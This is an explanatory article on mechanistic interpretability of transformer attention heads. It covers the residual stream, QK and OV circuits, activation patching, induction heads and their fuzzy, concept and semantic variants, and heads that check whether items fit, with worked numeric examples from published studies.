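# How attention heads detect abstract patterns such as opposites and sequence rules, and how language models store them as vectors

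## Attention heads and the residual stream

Attention heads are the components of a transformer language model that carry information from one position in a text to another. The transformer is the network design behind most current language models, which assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Given the prompt "hot: cold, up: down, big:", a language model of this kind outputs "small", although the prompt contains neither that word nor any mention of opposites. This is an example of in-context learning, in which a model does a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. If the model does better with the examples than without them, it uses them in some way, but the comparison doesn't show how.

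Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. For relations like "opposite of", researchers have traced part of the computation to particular attention heads and to function vectors, which are sums of head outputs that can make the model perform a task in a new prompt. Both depend on how a transformer stores and moves information.

### The residual stream

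A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither overwrites what it receives. Each adds its output to the vector already there, so after L layers the vector at a position is

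h_L = h_0 + (heads + MLP of layer 1) + … + (heads + MLP of layer L)

where h_0 is the embedding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every layer communicates through it. At the last position a final matrix turns the sum into one score per token in the vocabulary, called a logit, and the logits become probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, a researcher can work out how much any one head added to the logit for "small". The equation leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step which, for a fixed input, mostly reweights the contributions, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

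The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works with only 64 or 128. Two heads can therefore write to separate parts of the stream and never interact. Whatever a head writes stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it.

### One head, two circuits

At the current position, a head multiplies the residual stream by one matrix to get a query. At that position and every earlier one it multiplies the stream by another matrix to get a key. The score for a position is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension. Elhage and colleagues fold the two matrices into one, W_QK, and call this half of the head the QK circuit. Leaving out the constant divisor, the score of position s from position t is

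score = x_tᵀ W_QK x_s

where x_t and x_s are the residual streams at the two positions. A function called softmax then turns scores into weights: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose a head has three positions to choose from, with the invented scores 4, 1 and 0.

| Position | Score | e to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 54.6 | 0.94 |
| B | 1 | 2.7 | 0.05 |
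| C | 0 | 1.0 | 0.02 |

A lead of three points in score becomes a twentyfold lead in weight. (The weights add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding.)

The other half, the OV circuit, determines what the head writes. The head multiplies the stream at each position by a value matrix and an output matrix, together called W_OV, then sums the results using the attention weights and adds the total to the stream at the current position. If the transformed vectors at A, B and C contain some property in the amounts 2, −1 and 5, the head writes about 1.9 of it. C contributes almost nothing, even though it has the most of the property, because its attention weight is so small.

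The two circuits can be studied separately. Researchers can run a model, record every attention weight, and run it again with those weights frozen. If the model has only attention layers, its output is then a linear function of the tokens. Elhage and colleagues worked mostly with such models, of one or two layers. Using a summary statistic they considered imperfect, they judged that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were mainly copying, meaning that attending to a token raised the probability of that same token. The architecture does not require copying, however, and an OV circuit can just as well raise the probability of a different word.

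The split also limits what a head can express. A single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because separate factors determine which source token it attends to and how that token affects the output.

### Heads that use what earlier heads wrote

In the first layer, a key can reflect only the token at its position and, in some models, the position itself. A later head computes its key from a residual stream that earlier heads have already added to, so it can respond to information that the token itself does not contain.

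Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition. In Q-composition, the earlier output alters the later head's query, and in V-composition it alters the value, which changes the information the later head moves. In the two-layer model they examined most closely, only K-composition was significant, and it involved a single first-layer head that attended mainly to the previous token. That head supplied the keys for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

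Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, does something similar. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model processed the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". At the first "Sally", a group of heads had written a signal that the researchers labelled "last token was Aunt". An earlier head had carried this information over from the previous position, since the token "Sally" doesn't itself contain it. In principle, the position of "cold" in "hot: cold" could also carry a signal that the word is the opposite of its neighbour, and a later head could use that signal to choose which positions to attend to.

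### Patching, ablation and adding a vector

Researchers test whether a component matters by changing its output and checking whether the model's answer changes. In activation patching, they run the model on one prompt, save a component's output, and substitute it for that component's output during a run on another prompt. For example, a clean prompt might contain correct antonym pairs, and a corrupted prompt the same words paired at random. Copying one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run may restore the correct answer, "small", and copying in the other direction may remove it. A positive result shows that the component carries information that differs between the two prompts and affects the answer. Patching does not test the role of information that the prompts share.

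Researchers who copy activations in only one direction between the clean and corrupted runs can miss a head that matters. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that clean-to-corrupted patching tests whether an output is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while corrupted-to-clean patching tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. If the answer needs heads A and B together, restoring A alone does not recover it, because B is still corrupted. If either head is enough, corrupting A alone does not change the answer, because B still produces it.

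Ablation tests whether a model depends on a component for a task by replacing the component's output with zero or with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, since an activation of zero has no special meaning. Ablation can understate a head's importance when backup heads take over. In one study they cite, backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablation measured only the remaining 30%.

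The third intervention adds a vector, usually multiplied by some strength, to the residual stream and then lets the model finish its run. If this changes the output in the intended way, the vector is enough to cause that change, but the model may not ordinarily produce or rely on that vector.

### What it means for a property to be a direction

A direction is a fixed vector in the residual stream that represents a property. The dot product of the direction with the stream measures how much of the vector is present. Barez and colleagues use the word "feature" for any geometric structure in the activations that corresponds to a concept. Kamath and colleagues work with a narrower kind, the directions found by a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. People or other models then label each vector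 based on the text where it is active, so a label such as "last token was Aunt" is an interpretation and may be wrong.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 papers from 2025 alone that use the phrase, and found that its meaning varies among them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats it as a family of hypotheses. Saying that a property is "represented as a direction" may mean that one can read it off, that it has a causal effect, or that it acts linearly, and each claim needs its own evidence.

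Researchers usually show that a property can be read off a model's activations by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on them. The probe's success depends on how the experimenter describes the property. Lee and colleagues recount a study of a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, in which probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99% in the fourth of seven layers. A probe can also score well by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that researchers detect this with control tasks that give words random labels.

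A property that can be read from a model's activations may have no effect on its output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) describes the extreme case, a direction that perfectly distinguishes two prompts but that every later component multiplies by zero. More often the direction has an effect, but not the one its label suggests. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports a test on a 160-million-parameter model that scored below chance on a forced choice. A readable direction in its activations separated repeated from non-repeated mentions. If that direction had caused the errors, removing it should have raised accuracy. Instead, accuracy fell from 0.317 to 0.290 when the experimenters removed the direction once, and to 0.230 when they removed four times that amount.

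Two further experiments support this. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the features best aligned with a probe for truthfulness had little effect on the model's true-or-false answers. Features chosen by taking into account how active they were flipped the answers in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the positions showing objects influenced the count, although a probe could barely read it there. In the final layers, a probe could easily read the count, but changing it had no effect.

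Acting linearly is an even stronger claim. It means that adding more of the direction produces correspondingly more of the effect, and that the same vector works across different contexts. Steering a model by adding vectors depends on this, though *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that partial linearity is often enough. Some properties don't act linearly. Lee and colleagues list work showing that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B place the days of the week on a circle. The step from Monday to Tuesday therefore points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so no single vector can represent "one day later".

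The best-known formal account, which Lee and colleagues attribute to Park and colleagues, uses a slightly different division into three claims: word pairs that differ in one concept share a subspace, a probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. Park and colleagues proved that the three claims are equivalent under a suitable choice of geometry, but the proof covers only the last layer. Most experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has explained why. In practice, researchers studying heads should follow the rule that Lee and colleagues propose. When they make a claim about a direction, they should name the model, the place in it, the property and the data, and specify whether the model uses the property or a probe can merely read it.

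### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Features make it possible to explain why a head gave a position the score it did. Suppose a sparse autoencoder writes the stream at the current position as a sum of features f_i in amounts a_i, and the stream at an earlier position as a sum of features g_j in amounts b_j. The score is linear in each of the two streams, so it splits into a sum over pairs:

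score = Σ a_i b_j (f_iᵀ W_QK g_j) + terms for biases and for what the autoencoder failed to rebuild

Kamath and colleagues call this QK attribution. They rank the feature pairs by size and examine the largest. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was given "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", two kinds of pair stood out. In one, a "Mary" feature at the current position combined with a "token after Mary" feature at "Sue". In the other, features for the name of an aunt or uncle combined with each other. Cross terms between the two kinds were weak, so at least two independent matches directed the head's attention to "Sue".

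The list is a hypothesis until an intervention confirms it. When the same model was asked whether a banana is yellow, it used one set of heads whose scores rose with the pair yellow–banana and fell with red–banana, and another set whose scores did the reverse. The researchers then suppressed a "yellow" feature and injected a "red" one on the query side. Attention moved from the first set of heads to the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

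QK attribution is incomplete for many models because they rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text, which adds information that the residual stream does not contain. A more basic limit is that the method explains a position's score, while a head's output depends on weights, and each weight depends on the scores at all positions. In the worked example above, position A has a score of 4 and a weight of 0.94. If B's score rises from 1 to 7, A's score and the feature pairs behind it stay the same, but A's weight drops to 0.05. Kamath and colleagues can also compute attributions at the other positions, including negative ones, but they must still pick out the important ones by hand.

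## Induction heads, which find an earlier match and copy what followed

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated text. If the tokens A B occurred earlier in the prompt and A has just occurred again, the head raises the probability of B. Researchers write this rule as A B … A → B. It applies whatever A and B are, so a model with an induction head can continue a repeated sequence even if its tokens never occurred together in the training data.

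### The two-head circuit

Given the meaningless sequence "fox nine rope fox", with each word a single token, two heads in different layers work together to predict "nine" as the fifth token. The earlier one, a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. It writes the copy into a separate part of the residual stream, without overwriting the current token's embedding.

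| Position | Token | Mark from the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fox | none |
| 2 | nine | previous token: fox |
| 3 | rope | previous token: nine |
| 4 | fox | previous token: rope |

The later head is the induction head. At position 4, it computes its query from the token "fox" and its keys from the marks. Position 2 gets the highest score because its mark matches the query. The head's OV circuit then copies the token at position 2, which raises the logit for "nine". Position 1 contains "fox" itself but gets little attention because the keys depend on the marks.

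The same thing can be written as a formula. Let e_t be the embedding of the current token and e_{s−1} the embedding of the token just before position s. The previous-token head adds W_OV^prev e_{s−1} to the stream at s, so the part of the induction head's score that matters is

score ≈ e_tᵀ W_QK W_OV^prev e_{s−1}

The token at s does not appear in this expression, so it affects what the head writes but not where the head attends. For the circuit to work, the product of the two matrices must give a high value when both embeddings belong to the same token. Elhage and colleagues checked this with eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue here means roughly that some group of tokens raises the score for a match with itself. In their two-layer model, the eigenvalues of every induction head were overwhelmingly positive, both for this matching product and for the OV circuit, which does the copying. The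 check was not circular, because they had selected these heads for reading strongly from the previous-token head, and a strong connection could have had either sign.

When no mark matches, the induction heads in these small models attend to a special token at the start of the text and write almost nothing.

### Why one layer is not enough

A first-layer key contains nothing about earlier tokens, so a head in that layer can't distinguish a "nine" that followed "fox" from a "nine" that followed "rope". A head in a later layer can do so only after an earlier head has moved that information to the position of each "nine".

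Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this explanation by changing the architecture. They let each head blend the key at position j with the key at the position before it:

new key_j = a · key_j + (1 − a) · key_{j−1}

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns in training. With this change a single layer has everything it needs for induction. Ordinary one-layer models never formed induction heads and gained little from a longer context. One-layer models with blended keys did show the abrupt improvement in using context that deeper models go through when their induction heads appear. What a model needs, then, is a key that contains the preceding token, and a second layer is the usual way to get one.

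Ordinary one-layer models can only approximate induction with associations stored in their weights. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, the name "Ralph" is one token when a space precedes it and two tokens, "R" and "alph", when none does. Some heads in one-layer models attend from "R" back to an earlier "Ralph" and raise the probability of "alph". This works only for names whose fragments the model has learned, whereas an induction head can repeat any pair of tokens after seeing it once.

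Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that a mechanism other than the previous-token circuit can produce the same behaviour in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. GPT-2 adds information about position to the residual stream. An earlier head attends from the second "fox" to the first and copies the first one's position, 1, to the second. The induction head shifts this by one and attends to position 2. The earlier head therefore changes the query, rather than the keys as in the previous-token circuit.

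### The induction score

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour, since different circuits can do the same job. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (or of the last few tokens), which they call prefix matching. It must also raise the logit of the token it attends to, which they call copying.

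The induction score, which they call the prefix matching score, measures the first of these. For a block of n random tokens shown twice, it is

score = (1/n) Σ A(t, t − n + 1), summed over t from n + 1 to 2n

where A(t, s) is the head's attention weight from position t to position s. The earlier copy of the token at t is at t − n, so t − n + 1 is the position just after it. A perfect head scores 1. With a block of 50 tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly over everything up to the current position would score about 0.014.

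Using random tokens rules out other explanations for where a head attends. In ordinary text, a head might attend to "Potter" after "Harry" just because the two words often go together. In random text, no token makes another more likely, so only the repetition can explain where the head attends.

Copying has to be measured separately from prefix matching. In their larger models, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that scored high on prefix matching but negative on copying. These heads attended to the right token and then lowered its probability, so they are not induction heads. A typical literal copier, in layer 21 of a 40-layer model, scored 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying. Both measures are continuous and no head is perfect, so any cutoff for what counts as an induction head is partly a choice.

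### From toy models to larger ones

Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in 2021 in models with two attention layers and no MLPs. In their hardest test, they repeated a random sequence three times, and the heads still attended to the tokens that came next in the earlier copies. In March 2022, Olsson and colleagues reported on 34 models, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. All except the ordinary one-layer models formed induction heads. The heads were in the last layer of small models without MLPs, and mostly in the first half of the 24- and 40-layer models. The team also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, but called their evidence for this preliminary and indirect.

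The rule can also make predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after its induction heads formed. The later version was better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", a phrase of four tokens that occurs several times. It was worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before and the model predicted it again.

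Two outside researchers repeated parts of the work, and Olsson and colleagues published their comments with the paper. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, found likely induction heads in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onward. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how fully the simple description explains the heads in two-layer models. He replaced a head's real attention scores with idealised ones and measured how much this reduced the increase in loss caused by removing the head. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token eliminated 99% of the increase. For the induction head, using exact A B … A matches, and attending to the first token when there was no match, eliminated about 65%. Also allowing matches on two preceding tokens raised this to about 75%. These literal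 matches therefore left about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained, even in a very small model.

The rule A B … A → B is also incomplete when A has had more than one successor. If a text contains "fox nine" and later "fox seven", a third "fox" has two possible continuations. Saanum (2025) found that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, some induction heads favoured the most recent successor and others the first. Some also used the tokens before each earlier occurrence to attend to the predictive successor. Induction heads remain a standard example in the field, and Barez and colleagues use them as a case study in three chapters of their 2026 survey, on features, circuits and training.

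### Aunt Sally in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The random-token test shows that a head can match identical tokens, but not what it matches in ordinary text, where a repeated word usually has the same meaning each time. Kamath and colleagues examined this in Claude 3.5 Haiku with the text about Aunt Sally, which ends with a second "Aunt" that the model follows with "Sally". Earlier work at Anthropic had shown that information moved from the first "Sally" to the end of the prompt, but could not explain why the heads attended to that token rather than another.

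Both steps of the induction circuit are present, but each is more specific to meaning than in a toy model. In the heads that carry the "Aunt" signal to the first "Sally", the main contribution to the attention scores comes from a "first name" feature at "Sally" paired with a feature at "Aunt" for titles that precede names, which is also active on words like "Mr." These heads therefore don't seem to attend to "Aunt" merely because it is the previous token, though Kamath and colleagues left the role of position for later work. At the second "Aunt", another small set of heads attends back to "Sally" and promotes it as the next word. Their scores combine a general preference for names with a more specific preference for names of aunts and uncles.

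To test the second step, the researchers took the heads that carried most of the information from "Sally" to the final "Aunt" (about 3% to 10% of all heads). They reduced the "name of aunt/uncle" feature at "Sally", but only where it entered these heads' attention scores, so the information available for copying stayed the same. As they turned the feature down, the model stopped retrieving "Sally" from the prompt and began to predict generic names for an aunt. This is good evidence that the feature directs the heads' attention in this text.

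Backup heads probably inflate the number of heads involved. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads.

In the longer prompt about Aunt Mary Sue, there were two independent matches, one on "Mary" and one on the name of an aunt or uncle, and a constant term on the query side that favoured names of any kind. These contributions add up in the score, so their effects multiply in the attention weight before softmax divides by the total. Suppose each of the two main matches adds 2 points to the score. A position with one match then gets about 7.4 times the weight of a position with neither, and a position with both gets about 55 times. A head can therefore single out "Sue" even if each match alone also fits other words in the text.

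Kamath and colleagues chose these heads for their role in particular prompts rather than their score on random tokens, and they expect the heads to do other things elsewhere. The experiment shows how this model repeated a name, but it does not establish that the heads meet the strict definition of an induction head.

### Writing attention features as rules

Labels such as "name of aunt/uncle" depend on someone reading the texts in which a feature is active. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) try to replace them with explicit rules computed from the model's weights. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every head in GPT-2 small, then used two numbers to explain when an output feature becomes active. The attention score measures how strongly an input feature at the current position makes the head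 attend to an input feature at an earlier position. The value score measures how much the earlier feature raises or lowers the output feature once the head attends to it.

If both numbers are high, the result is a skip-gram rule, such as "[Canadian city] … speaks → English". One first-layer feature in GPT-2 small follows the rule "If … then" almost exactly. Its highest-scoring pair has "If" as the earlier token and "then" as the current one, and the texts that most strongly activate the feature contain both.

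An absence rule arises when a feature attracts attention but has a negative value score. In the paper's example, "Montreal" should suppress "English", although other Canadian cities promote it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Toronto" has an attention score of 2 and a value of +1, while "Montreal" has an attention score of 4 and a value of −1. If only "Toronto" is present, the output is +1. If both are present, "Montreal" takes 88% of the attention and the output falls to −0.76, so the "English" feature stays inactive. If promoting and suppressing words instead attract equal attention, the result is a counting rule, in which the sign of the output depends on which kind is more frequent.

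Friedman and colleagues measured how well skip-gram rules predict whether a feature is active, using 100 features from each head. About 100 rules per feature were enough to describe most features well, but in higher layers, features needed more rules and the predictions were worse. Suppression was common even in the first layer. According to the abstract, over a fourth of features had absence rules; according to the introduction, over a third of skip-gram features had at least one distractor. Absence rules and distractors matter for interpretation because someone who reads only texts where a feature is active will never see the words that turn it off.

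Induction heads are a hard case for this method. To rank the rules, Friedman and colleagues assume that the features that attract attention also affect the output, though they acknowledge that this isn't always true. It is false in an induction head, where the mark "previous token: fox" attracts the attention and the token "nine" determines the output. A list of token rules would also be enormous, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs A B. The head doesn't need to store these pairs because it matches A and copies B with separate circuits.

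### Where literal matching fails

An induction head that only matches identical tokens cannot complete "hot: cold, big:" with "small". No word in the prompt repeats, so at "big" the head finds no earlier match. The colon repeats, but the earlier colon was followed by "cold", so at the final colon the head promotes "cold", which is wrong. If the prompt also included the pair "up: down", the head might promote "down" instead, depending on which successor it attends to more. A head that matches on two tokens would look for an earlier "big:" and find nothing.

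Better matching alone would not solve the problem, because the needed word, "small", is nowhere in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues found that some heads that pass the random-token test also match translations and more abstract patterns, and *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* separates "token induction heads", which copy verbatim, from "concept induction heads", which copy meanings. But a head that attended perfectly to "cold", the answer to an earlier example, and then copied it would still promote "cold".

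## Heads that match by meaning, sound or position

In fuzzy induction, the second A in the rule A B … A → B can be a different token that resembles the first in meaning, sound or position. The head still attends to B and promotes it. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe such heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found them with an Anthropic tool, also called HeadVis, for browsing the texts in which a head attends most strongly and splitting its attention scores into features. The heads match words across languages, a word with its opposite, "aunt" with "uncle", and the first item of one list with the first item of another.

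Suppose a text contains "hot soup" and later the word "cold". A head that matches opposites would attend from "cold" to "soup" and promote "soup". The head uses the opposition between "hot" and "cold" only to determine where to attend. Producing an opposite takes a different kind of OV circuit.

### How "gleam" matches "dream"

In one rhyming text, a head attended most strongly from the second of the two tokens in "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not occurred earlier in the text, so this could not be literal induction. Luger and colleagues applied QK attribution to this match and split the head's output into features in a similar way. The largest terms correspond closely to those of a literal induction head.

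| Place | Literal induction | The rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| Query, at the current token | current token is X | "ea" sound at the end of a line |
| Key, at the attended token | token after X | line break after an "ee" sound |
| Value, at the attended token | current token is Y | current token is a line break |
| Output, at the current token | say Y | say a line break |

A line break has no sound, so an earlier layer must have written the sound of "dream" at that position. At "gleam", the feature for the shared sound combines with this stored information to give a high attention score, and the head attends to the line break. The OV circuit then copies information from that position and raises the logit for a line break after "gleam". The head therefore helps predict that the line ends here, because an earlier line ended on the same sound, but it does not choose the rhyming word.

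Only the first two rows of the table differ in kind, so the abstraction is all in the QK circuit, and the OV circuit copies as it would in literal induction.

One head can match both exactly and loosely, because separate matches add up in its score, as they did for Aunt Mary Sue. An earlier "gleam" would match in both token and sound, so it would score higher than "dream", which matches only in sound. The head in Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to match in both ways, because in the same text it also attended from the end of "I'm" to the token that had followed an earlier "I'm".

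The explanation of the rhyme is based on attributions for a single example, and Luger and colleagues report no intervention on this head. The best causal evidence for the general idea is still the Aunt Sally experiment by Kamath and colleagues, which changed only what the heads matched.

The idea goes back to Olsson and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that the mechanism of literal induction could naturally be reused for more general in-context learning. If the queries and keys encode the meanings or sounds of tokens as well as their identities, the same comparison produces a fuzzy match.

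In Claude 3.5 Haiku, induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely. The usual induction score does not measure this difference. Luger and colleagues computed the score on ordinary text instead of random tokens, but their version still counts only attention between identical prefixes, so it excludes matches such as "gleam" with "dream".

### Concept induction heads, which copy a meaning

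Copying a token works for a line break, which is the same after any rhyme, but it can fail in translation. Suppose a text contains "the cat sleeps" and then "le chat". A head that matches "chat" with "cat" attends to "sleeps", but copying that token would put an English word into a French sentence. The model has to carry over the meaning of "sleeps" without its spelling.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) presents evidence that concept induction heads do this in four open models of roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters. To find them, the researchers looked for heads that carry a whole word at once. The word "waxwing", for example, takes up three tokens, "w", "ax" and "wing". A clean prompt contained random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens followed by "w". In the corrupted prompt, the first half consisted of other tokens, so there was no "waxwing" to copy. The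 researchers took a head's output at the token just before the final "w" in the clean run, patched it into the corrupted run, and measured the probability of "ax":

concept copying score = average of [P(second token, patched) − P(second token, unpatched)]

The researchers averaged across 1,024 names of people and things. A head that carried only the next token would promote "w" but not "ax". To find token induction heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the first random token.

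Single heads had small effects. The best concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second token by 0.11 percentage points, roughly ten times as much as the next-best head. Some heads also raised the probability of the second token in random strings, but in every model the largest effect for random strings was at most a third as large as the largest effect for real names. This suggests that the heads carry meaningful units and not just lists of tokens.

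Token heads attend to the next token to be copied, while concept heads tend to attend to the last token of the next word, where models usually store the meaning of the whole word. In Llama-2-7b, token copying scores correlated with attention to the next token at r = 0.63, and concept copying scores with attention to the next word's last token at r = 0.44.

Removing whole groups of heads gives stronger evidence. The researchers gave the models a numbered list of ten words, followed by a second list of their translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies, and asked for the last item. When they replaced the outputs of the top concept heads in Llama-2-7b with averages, accuracy fell on translations, synonyms and antonyms but not on exact copies. When they did the same to the token heads, the model could no longer copy nonsense strings but could still do the tasks that depend on meaning. It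 could copy ordinary English words in both cases, since either group of heads can do it.

In these lists, a head can find the right word by matching the item number exactly, and the abstraction is in what it copies. The scoring test for concept induction heads also allows an exact match, because the random tokens before "waxwing" repeat exactly. A head may therefore have a high concept copying score even if its QK circuit matches only identical tokens.

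Two further experiments show what kind of information the heads copy. With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it had been copying word for word, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a one-line expression with the same result, although the other three models in this test got the code wrong or changed what it did. In the second experiment, the researchers took the outputs of the top concept heads from a prompt that translated the word for "child" from Spanish to Italian. They patched these outputs into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama-2-7b then tended to output the Chinese word for "child", and the effect was greatest with 80 heads. The heads had evidently carried a meaning that the model could express in another language.

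Something else in the model must determine which language to use, or whether to give a synonym or an opposite. When the researchers instead patched function-vector heads, which carry the task, from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the output changed to English but kept the word's meaning.

Concept heads and token heads are less clearly separated for single-token words, so token heads may help with meaning there. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also harmed the copying of nonsense, and in Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms. The researchers suggest that the two kinds may be partly fused in Pythia, which trained on 0.3 trillion tokens while the other models trained on at least 2 trillion, but they say they have no good explanation.

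### Semantic induction heads, which output a related item

*Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "semantic induction head" for a head that attends to one item of a related pair and promotes the other. In the paper's example, the head attends to "pen" and raises the logit of "writing", because a pen is used for writing. The related word is the output here, whereas in fuzzy induction the relation helps to select a position.

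They tested InternLM2-1.8B, a model with 24 layers of 16 heads, on 1,000 annotated texts. For each related pair, they considered only heads whose attention to the first item was more than 2.2 times their attention to any other token. They then computed a relation index:

relation index = q(second item) / Σ q(token), summed over the distinct tokens so far

where q is the amount by which the head's output raises a token's probability above the average for those tokens, or zero if it does not. An index of 0.3 means that the second item received 30% of the total increase. For the links between a subject and its verb and between a verb and its object, some heads had indices close to 0.3. When Ren and colleagues replaced the second item with an arbitrary word, the tenth token of the text, the indices stayed below 0.1. They also tested seven relations of meaning, among them "part of", "used for"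 and "hyponym of" (a kind of), and found between 5 and 15 heads for each.

There is reason to doubt that the OV circuit itself stores relations of meaning. Ren and colleagues replaced names that spanned several tokens with single capital letters so that their index would work. B and D have no built-in connection, so the model could learn that they were related only from the surrounding sentence. Earlier layers may have already written "D" at the position of "B", in which case the semantic induction head just passed it on. The index does not distinguish this from a head that computes the related item itself.

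The terms are easy to confuse because they all contain the word "induction", although the last kind does not have to match anything.

| Kind of head | What the definition or test requires it to match | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Literal (token) induction | an identical token | the token it attends to |
| Fuzzy induction | a similar meaning, sound or position | the token it attends to |
| Concept induction | identical tokens, in the scoring test | the meaning of the whole word |
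| Semantic induction | nothing; it need only attend to one item of a pair | the other item |

### Heads that check whether two items fit

The output of some heads depends on whether two items fit together. The clearest case is the concordance and discordance heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which respond in opposite ways to a yellow and a red banana. These heads compare the stated colour with "banana" directly. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to first retrieve the usual colour of a banana and then compare it with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence of this.

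A concordance head attends from a colour word to "banana" when the colour matches. Its OV circuit turns fairly general features of the noun into a feature for "plausible properties of things", which leads to the answer "Yes". A discordance head attends to "banana" when the colour does not match, and writes a feature for "discordant statements", which leads to "No". The attended word is the same in both cases, and much of the information about whether the statement is true comes from which head attends to it.

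Besides swapping the two colour features, the interventions on this prompt included scaling up the output of concordance or discordance heads. Scaling up a single head was enough to reverse the answer, and combining several heads strengthened the effect. Changing "No" to "Yes" with the concordance heads required a stronger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" with the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while one discordance head may be a strong sign that something is wrong.

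The same heads also responded to arithmetic. When the model judged whether 18 + 5 = 23, they attended from "23" to "5", and a feature for numbers at intervals of five raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores. When 6 replaced 5, the effects reversed. Here too, the researchers saw no clear sign that the model first computed the sum. They leave open what range of properties these heads can check.

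Luger and colleagues found another head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responds to a mismatch. From "Madrid", it attended to Messi rather than to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. To test this pattern, they generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and claimed that all were in one country, although one was not. In 98% of cases, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

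They call this same-set suppression. To see how it works, they measured the cosine similarity between queries and keys, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. After the researchers subtracted the averages over countries and over cities, a country's query had a mean similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a similarity of +0.17, so the head's query and key matrices reverse the sign.

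The head therefore attends more to the foreign city because it gives the others low scores, not because it gives the foreign city a high one. Suppose the four matching cities each score −3 and the foreign one scores 0. Softmax over the five then gives the foreign city about 83% of the weight and each of the others about 4%.

In ordinary text the pattern is harder to see. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word, "a". The two main features in this match were Ivory Coast in the query and Zambia in the key. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and had written Zambian features at "a", another case of K-composition. When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries, however, the median attention was 0.27, so a mismatch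 of country does not fully explain the original 0.87. Some of the head's other strong examples do not involve places.

Heads of this kind could signal that "cold" is the opposite of "hot" in "hot: cold" by checking one word against the other, as a concordance head checks "yellow" against "banana". Neither group tested its relation-checking heads on lists of antonyms.

### Finding a matching subspace by comparing cases

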